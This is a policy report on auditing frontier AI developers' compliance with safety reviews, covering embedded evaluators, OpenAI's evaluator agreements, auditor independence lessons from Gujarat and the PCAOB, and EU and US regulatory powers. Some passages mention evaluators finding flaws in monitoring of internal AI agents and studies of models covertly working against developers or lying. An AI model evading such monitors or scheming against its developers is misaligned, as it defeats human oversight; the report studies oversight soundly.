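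Reviewers also need to turn a framework's promises into something they can test. One option is a control framework, which breaks each promise into specific measures that are either in place or not. For training runs, a measure might be that the cluster blocks any job without an approved review. Another option is to grade how mature a process is, from improvised to continuously improved, and count the company as compliant if it reaches a target grade. Grading seems a poor fit for training runs, because a company can have an excellent review process and still skip it for an urgent run.

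### Working inside the company

Many of the records in the first table are too sensitive to send to an outsider. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with access to systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees doing similar work. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can allow deeper access with less risk of leaks, because the material stays on the developer's equipment and premises.

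Evaluators can test a system, ask the people who built it how they expect it to behave, and read the internal reports about it. Disagreements among these sources are often worth investigating. Evaluators on site can follow up quickly, whereas remote evaluators may have to negotiate each new request. Charnock and colleagues recommend granting requests for relevant information by default and giving evaluators a specific reason for any refusal.

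They want the assessments to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. US regulators station at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and keep staff permanently at the largest banks. A permanent presence would also suit checks on training runs, since a new run can start at any time. But people who share an office for years can become reluctant to criticise each other, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that co-workers based elsewhere periodically review the evaluators' findings.

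The paper addresses risks from developers' own use of AI. Its minimum programme covers the monitoring of internal agents, the security restrictions on them, and alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intend). It does not include counting training runs or checking their reviews, but the same access would make both possible. Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to extend to other areas, including compliance with any future agreements on the pace of AI development.

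### What outsiders have been able to examine

Charnock and colleagues date the first embedded assessment to March 2026. David Rein of METR spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents (METR, 2026). He found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic had patched by the time METR published its report. None severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6. METR described one flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems, which is a good argument for letting assessors work on site.

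METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, ran a similar pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that stayed in the building. They also found flaws in the monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had redacted. OpenAI later told them it had fixed the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

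The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was separate and had tighter limits. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the researchers could not query the main model involved and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The visit was originally planned to last only two days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). There was so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

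Most outside assessments have had less access than any of these. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June with API access to the finished model and to a version without the usual safeguards, and with answers to a questionnaire. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. This was roughly an AAL-1 audit, which could provide some evidence of what the model can do but not of how many training runs came before it.

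For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered questions about how they use AI agents internally. Charnock and colleagues note that the companies could not veto publication, and cite METR's finding that developers differ in how thoroughly they track their own compute use. An auditor can't do much compute accounting if a company keeps poor records, even if the company is willing to share them.

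### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations that study AI models. According to ITPro, the company offered them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Mother Jones describe the terms in more detail.

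| Assessor | Subject | Time and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | A sample of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records from that run | One run; a second assessment, of monitoring, awaits agreement on its scope |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and records of changes to training | OpenAI chooses the staff they can interview and can withhold information on several grounds |
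| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, test results and safety case documents | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers; no public results on models that are only for internal use |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

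None of the four is due to check how many training runs had a safety review. Mowshowitz objects more generally that none of them will examine whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which he considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. The earlier assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI didn't count reviews either. METR's new assessment comes closest because it concerns a particular run, but a model can behave well even if its team skipped the review. Transluce will see safety case documents, and in early 2027 it may get information on how test results influence release decisions. That information could show whether OpenAI takes its tests seriously, but only for the models Transluce is allowed to study.

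Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements as useful work by credible organisations, but doesn't think they amount to employee-level access. The assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, for instance. He quotes Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI researcher who saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access despite Altman's promise. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase and points out that there are no standard terms for embedded assessments yet. Observers could reasonably judge the programme by its second phase, if OpenAI goes ahead with one.

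Adding a check of reviews might not take much work. An assessor who could read the records of OpenAI's Control Room could probably count the RL runs and their approvals within days, then compare a few with the cluster's logs. Finding runs missing from those records would take longer.

### Trading access for data and computing power

When a company refuses access to its models, auditors might make up for it with more data or more computing power. Goyal and colleagues tested how far this works. They varied three resources: how much of a model's internal calculation the auditor can see, how many queries the auditor can make, and the size of the auditor's own analysis program, a neural network called a probe. The best performance they could achieve with a given combination is

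P(access, data, compute).

A level curve connects all the combinations with the same value of P. If, say, 100 queries without internal access gave the same accuracy as 20 queries with it, both combinations would lie on the same curve, and an auditor could accept 80 more queries in place of internal access.

The results depended heavily on the task. In the first task, the auditor estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and allowed between four and 100 queries per estimate. More queries and larger probes improved the estimates more than greater access did.

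In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access mattered most here, and the model's early hidden layers (the early stages of its calculation) were the most useful. The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer was crucial, but further layers added little, and data and compute helped modestly. For kinds of lie absent from the probe's training data, more access sometimes didn't help, but more compute still helped.

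Only part of this carries over to checks of company process. Querying the model can't establish whether the head of safety approved a run before it started. Goyal and colleagues suggest that their method could also include logs and documentation, but they didn't test either. They could train the probes because they knew the right answer for every model, but nobody has a large set of AI developers whose true compliance rates are known.

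The second task is the closest parallel, because a developer that swaps a model's answers resembles one that shows an auditor the log of a different run. Access mattered in that experiment, and common sense suggests it matters for records too, since 20,000 entries from a falsified log are no more useful than 200. An auditor who suspects substitution needs records closer to their source, such as the cluster's own job records or a cloud provider's bill. This is only an analogy, and the experiment used small models built for the purpose.

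Process checks allow some trade-offs. If a developer won't release a whole log, an auditor may learn nearly as much from a random sample, provided the auditor draws it. In the Hugging Face investigation, the researchers had more material than they could read, so more people and time would have improved the results even without further access.

### What developers object to

Developers' most obvious concern is trade secrets. A safety case describes how a company trains its models, and a register of runs shows what it is working on. Reading rooms are an established way to protect such information. In US patent cases, opposing experts may have to read source code on a secured computer at a law firm, without taking copies, while someone logs each visit. European Central Bank inspectors work in a lockable room with read-only access to the relevant systems. In company mergers, a "clean team" sees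 the confidential figures but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict of interest.

Evaluators who read documents in a reading room can still remember what they read. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, similar to the one-year ban on certain senior US bank examiners working for banks they have supervised. They add that these evaluators could pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

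Security is a more serious objection. Homewood and colleagues describe how an insider at Amazon Web Services discovered a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access sensitive data from the bank Capital One. They also cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. Their remedies include vetting reviewers, dividing the work so nobody sees everything, and recording which files each person opens.

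Checking reviews is also less dangerous than many other kinds of audit, because it mostly involves reading. An auditor doesn't need a copy of the model weights to check that a run was approved before it started. If the auditor has to repeat part of the training, an isolated cluster of the kind Shavit suggested would keep the weights and data from leaving.

At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, a month-long run on 20,000 chips would cost $28.8 million, and a $1 million audit would add about 3.5%. That excludes the time employees spend answering questions and finding documents. Homewood and colleagues suggest appointing one person to handle requests, holding an initial planning session, and doing an internal review first to fix obvious problems. Some of the expense and work is the same for a small company as for a large one, so smaller developers would have a better case for a shorter audit.

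Companies also fear that whatever they show an auditor could end up in court. A federal court once ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. California is already suing OpenAI, so a company lawyer would have good reason to worry about a list of late reviews. Assessment agreements can require evaluators to warn the company of any legal demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. Charnock and colleagues accept that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would provide little assurance.

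### What the company may remove from the report

The usual compromise over publication is to give developers a narrow right to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting a developer remove material that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues also propose that evaluators state whether the redactions affect their conclusions.

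In a report of a compliance rate, the developer could black out project names, data sources and grader details. It should not be able to remove the number of covered runs, the number that complied, or the number that the auditor couldn't check. Delaying publication by a few months would address most of the concern a company might have that even the total reveals how fast it is working.

Some assessment agreements could also include an exit clause that lets a company block publication of the findings. Charnock and colleagues mention this as a way to encourage participation, but recommend against letting developers suppress results. Suppression would be particularly damaging when the findings are compliance rates. If companies with 95% compliance published their rates and those with 60% withheld theirs, the published average would be high regardless of the industry's actual compliance.

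Apollo's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions. Suppose an auditor worked under the same terms and an engineer mentioned that a team had written its safety review a week after training began. Without records showing when the review was written and when training began, the auditor couldn't publish the engineer's account if the company refused to confirm it. The auditor should at least be free to count that run as unverified.

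## Whether the auditors can be relied on

An auditor with full access may still report fewer violations than there are. Suppose an auditor examines all 40 of the hypothetical developer's registered runs and reports only five of the 12 that are in violation. The published compliance rate would be 87.5% instead of 70%. Honest mistakes could explain the gap, but so could the auditor's dependence on the developer. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor may lose next year's contract over a harsh report. An unpaid auditor still needs the developer's permission to come back. Some auditors also lack the expertise to recognise a violation, and others find one but have no right to publish it.

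### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution control in India. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for factories with high pollution potential. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, which measured the plant's emissions in three seasons and reported to the state regulator. The scheme had safeguards on paper. For example, a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed inaccurate reports.

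Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. Their sample was the 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to have these audits. A random draw placed 233 of them in the new system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

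1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to accept them.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The researchers call these repeat measurements backchecks.
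4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants in the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

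| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of particulates just below the limit (75% to 100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck readings of particulates in the same band | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of compliant readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| Readings that auditors reported as compliant over the two years | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Readings within the limits in a final independent survey | 57.3% | 60.0% |

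Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. Many auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, than plants in the old one. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives this as a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

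The table shows a small rise in the share of readings within the limits, but it is not statistically significant. The plants that cut their pollution were mainly the worst polluters, and many of them presumably remained above the limit. The worst polluters also had the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

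Better auditing lowered the reported compliance rate by 15 points while actual compliance stayed about the same. An AI developer that switched to a more independent auditor could likewise appear to become less compliant.

### What each change contributed

The experiment shows that the four changes worked as a package. Every plant in the new system got all four, so the results don't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. For example, if a central pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants could keep looking for a lenient one.

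The evidence on two of the changes is weaker. In the new system, reported pollution fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. The jump suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently had a backcheck at one plant in the old system also reported more accurately at other plants in that system. This fits the idea that the risk of a second measurement improves accuracy, although the researchers call the evidence tentative.

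The data rule out the explanation that the new system simply attracted better auditors. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and they reported more violations at plants that had not chosen them.

The trial also lasted only two years, and auditors might have colluded with the people checking them had it run longer. The regulator was convinced enough to extend the reforms across the state in 2015, using software that assigns auditors at random.

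### Inspections of financial auditors

American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made those firms subject to inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspects smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to review. The firm has no influence over the selection, according to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025). The inspectors read the auditors' working papers and interview the staff.

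The best-known result is the share of reviewed audits with a serious deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the latest rates for the six largest firms, which the PCAOB published in August 2026.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits reviewed in 2025 |
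|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

The combined rate for the four largest firms fell from 20% to 8% in a year. Smaller firms do much worse, and the rate for all firms was about 39% in 2024. The board found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

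A rate of 8% does not mean that 8% of company accounts are wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of the 312 audits in the table led a company to correct its accounts. But the Center represents the audit profession, and companies correct errors only after someone finds them, so the figure doesn't prove that the other 311 sets of accounts were right. The 8% rate may also differ from the share of all the firms' audits that are deficient, because inspectors choose mostly risky audits, which probably raises the rate, but review only parts of each one, which lowers it.

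The fall to 8% may also reflect a change in the inspectors. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), notes that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The post suggests that the board removed findings after firms objected, but admits that this is speculation. EY attributes the improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

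Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps exchanges between inspectors and firms confidential. If the PCAOB reviewed a random group of audits each year with a fixed method and published that group's deficiency rate separately, changes in how it selects audits could no longer affect that rate. A body that inspected AI auditors could do this from the start.

### Who assesses AI developers

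AI auditing has no such inspectors yet, and the developers choose who assesses them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between the companies and their evaluators, who have no uniform rules to rely on. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for independent external evaluation but doesn't specify how it should work.

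The organisations face different pressures. METR, a nonprofit, has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has used free model access and computing credits from them. Faculty, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator, belongs to the consulting firm Accenture and has commercial reasons to keep a client. An evaluator that refuses fees can still come under pressure. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", because the developer can withdraw it (Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*).

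The teams are also small. Six METR employees work inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research's team at OpenAI is the same size. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because auditors can't audit a role they don't understand. That standard seems too strict for checking whether a review came before a run, which takes careful reading of dates and records. It is more reasonable for judging whether a change to a grader invalidated the approved safety case.

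Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors among a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help, but a small field has few people to rotate.

The Gujarat reforms would be difficult to copy for the same reason. Gujarat had 42 audit firms available to audit its plants in the first year. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, choosing among them at random offers limited protection, since each can expect to be assigned the same developer again soon. Paying auditors from a common fund would be easier to copy. Developers could contribute according to their computing capacity, and a regulator or independent trustee could appoint the auditors. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as they certainly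 do in AI.

### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". But as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Reuters also saw a contract that lets a developer stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information.

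Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI said it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

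Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the three tiers of terms for outside evaluators that Anthropic set out on 15 October. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact some of their material, but they can challenge the redactions in public. The third tier adds employee-like access. METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first.

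These terms make METR's findings much more credible than those of a first-tier auditor. If a first-tier auditor found that 70% of training runs complied, readers would learn the figure only if Anthropic agreed. Anthropic says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable.

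Evaluators may hold back even when the developer has no veto. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI and edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of non-public information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that, when drafting, editing and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This is why an auditor's right of access shouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

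Another measure under discussion would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make it harder for an auditor to notice that one developer's reviews are much weaker than another's. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter from evaluators calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

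### A body that audits the auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The paper also recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and observe a waiting period when moving between industry and audit roles. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

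The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certification would give developers a defence in some injury lawsuits. Developers would then have a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to prefer the most lenient certifier, much as Gujarat's plants did. The 2025 version of AB 1405, another California bill, would have the state keep a public register of AI auditors and take reports of misconduct by them. This would make it easier to identify auditors with a record of complaints, although a developer happy with a lenient report is unlikely to complain. Under either bill, someone would still need to repeat part of the auditor's work.

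### Estimating what an auditor missed

The auditor in the opening example reported five violations and cleared 35 runs. Suppose an oversight body picks ten of the cleared runs at random, examines them thoroughly and finds two violations. Then

estimated missed violations = 2/10 × 35 = 7.

Adding the five reported violations gives 12, so the estimated compliance rate is 28 of 40, or 70%. The auditor apparently found only five of the 12, or 42%. Unlike the correction formula for imperfect checks, this method doesn't require anyone to know the auditor's sensitivity in advance. It assumes that the second team makes no mistakes and that all five reported violations are real, though the second team could check those five as well.

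Ten files give only a very rough estimate. The exact 95% interval is two to 17 missed violations, which puts the compliance rate between 45% and 82.5%. An oversight body could measure the auditor's reliability more precisely by combining files from several clients or years. If it re-examined 100 of 350 cleared runs and found 20 violations, it would estimate that 20% of cleared runs were in violation, give or take about seven percentage points.

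A small sample is more useful as a deterrent. If the body re-examined 20% of the 35 cleared runs, the rate used in Gujarat, it would check seven. If the auditor had missed violations in seven of the 35, the body would have an 82% chance of selecting at least one of them. For this to deter the auditor, it must not know which files the body will choose, and it must have something to lose, such as accreditation or part of the fee.

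For at least a few training runs, the second team should return to the cluster's own records and question the engineers, because the auditor's file could look perfect even if the developer had given the auditor a false network log. PCAOB inspectors read the auditor's working papers, which can show that the auditor signed without enough evidence. The engineering colleges in Gujarat measured the pollution again, which showed whether the auditor's answer was right. The second team also needs a different source of income from the first. The colleges that did the backchecks in Gujarat were not eligible to audit the plants in the study.

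### What internal audit can add

Large companies also have internal auditors, who check how the company manages its risks and report to the board instead of the managers whose work they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that AI developers should consider setting up such a function, because existing outside assessments mostly concern particular models and seldom cover company-wide controls. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risk.

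The main advantage of internal auditors is that they can work with secrets a company would never show an outsider. They can also check controls continuously. Every week, they could compare the register with the cluster's job records and tell the board about any training run without a review. An outside auditor who comes once a year would then have a more complete register to sample from, but should still test how the internal team did its work.

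Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and of governance (such as who can approve a release). Model audits need scarce specialists and go out of date quickly, while governance audits are cheaper and last longer. Checking whether the right people approved a run before it started is mostly governance work, so a developer could begin without hiring many machine learning experts. Checking whether the team trained what the reviewers approved would also require technical staff.

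The company can also outsource some or all of this work. In a mixed arrangement, a chief audit executive employed by the company directs outside specialists and decides which of them see the most sensitive material. In-house teams reduce the risk of leaks, but their independence is more doubtful, especially at a young company where the founders dominate the board. Internal auditors depend on the developer for their whole income, so their findings can't replace an outside audit. But the auditors can leave a dated record that the board knew about unreviewed runs, which an investigator could later ask to see.

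## What regulators can compel and what staff can disclose

A dated record that the board knew about unreviewed runs helps an investigator only if the company has to hand it over. Auditors working under contract see what the developer agreed to show them, whereas a regulator may be able to demand the rest and penalise a refusal. However, regulators' powers over AI developers are new and mostly concern documents about models and incidents. None was designed to produce a count of training runs. Employees often know about a skipped review long before any official does, so verification depends a good deal on whether they can report it safely.

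### Powers in Europe and the American states

The European Commission has the widest powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand any information it needs to check compliance, including a model's technical documentation, which must cover the training method, the computation used and the training time. If the documents aren't enough, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For the evaluation, it can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

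These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe $600 million. The same maximum applies to a developer that gives incomplete or misleading answers or refuses access for an evaluation. This is sensible, because a company with something to hide might otherwise find it cheaper to pay the fine for not answering.

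The Act also comes closer than the American laws to creating a list of large runs. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. But the duty applies to models rather than runs, and runs that never lead to a product on the EU market may fall outside it. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models gives officials no right to enter a data centre.

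California's SB 53 relies on reports from the companies. Developers must submit regular summaries of risk from internal use, and must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A run that skipped its review but caused no harm doesn't count as a critical safety incident, so the state would not hear about it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 gives the attorney general no right to inspect premises or training logs, so the office must rely on its general power to subpoena documents and testimony.

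New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting time to 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Unlike California's law, Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028. These audits take place even if no one suspects a problem, whereas a regulator usually sends a subpoena because it already suspects one. How much the audits reveal about training runs will depend on whether the developer's framework has a rule about reviewing those runs.

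| Law | Who can demand information, and what | Right to enter premises | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission: documents, other necessary information, access to the model and source code | None in the chapter on general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries; the attorney general can subpoena more under general law | None in SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
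| New York, RAISE Act | The state receives incident reports and disclosures | No routine inspection of data centres | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Private auditors: records, staff and systems; federal officials: the larger developers' assessment reports and supporting materials | For auditors, with on-site review if the developer insists | $1 million per violation per day |

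The American state penalties look small compared with the $25 million fine needed to deter the developer in the earlier example. Bad publicity, lawsuits, and a court order to stop could make up some of the difference.

### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would give outsiders much better access. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (RL). A developer therefore couldn't stay under the threshold by splitting the work between a text-based run and a later RL run, and even a tiny RL run would produce a covered model if it started from one already over the threshold.

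The duties increase with a company's size, measured over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The auditor would get timely access to all reasonably necessary records, staff and systems, including unredacted versions of anything the developer had published. The developer could require auditors to read the material on its premises and could restrict copying and note-taking.

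This access would let an auditor calculate a compliance rate, but the bill doesn't require one. The auditor has to report whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework and describe any material deviations. Because the bill sets no percentage, one auditor might call the hypothetical developer substantially compliant with 28 of 40 runs properly reviewed, and another might not. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. If these required a register of runs and a review of each one, auditors could count how many registered runs had been reviewed.

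Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safeguards were good enough and report to the developer and the government at the same time, at least every six months. Officials could ask for the unredacted report and the material it was based on.

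The developer would still choose and pay its auditor and its IVO. The bill bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and forbids fees that depend on the result, but a developer could still rehire an auditor because it was lenient. The Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings could correct some of this, much as repeat measurements did in Gujarat. It would work best if a different IVO did the second assessment, which the bill doesn't specify. IVOs would also be immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from the models they assess, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Immunity may be necessary to attract firms, but it removes one reason to be careful, which the threat of losing a licence would have to replace.

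Because the penalty accumulates daily, a 25-day violation could cost $25 million, the amount needed in the deterrence example. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a stronger power for imminent catastrophic risks, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one. Disobeying a suspension could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day. The summary lists no power for government inspectors to enter a data centre.

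Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill in July 2026 with sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and there appears to have been no action since. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive has endorsed the bill's plan for outside reviews.

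The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law this clause is aimed at. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, Illinois might never carry out the audits it has planned for 2028. The bill's federal audits would probably be a good replacement, because they come with broad access and daily penalties. The loss would be greater if Congress weakened the federal audits during negotiations but kept the ban on state rules.

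### The White House Accord

The agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 gives nobody any power to demand records. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary statement of principles that commits the companies to "robust internal controls". The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed it, as did OpenAI's Greg Brockman. It was still non-binding when California sued OpenAI in November, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes.

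The Accord might still have some legal effect, because a company that publicly promises strong controls and doesn't have them could face a claim that it misled its customers. California is making that kind of argument against OpenAI about the company's earlier statements on safety. But a prosecutor would need evidence that the controls were missing, and the Accord doesn't help anyone get it.

### California's suit against OpenAI

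California's dealings with OpenAI show how little a regulator may learn even when it uses its legal powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta served the company an investigative subpoena about six weeks before he sued. The subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

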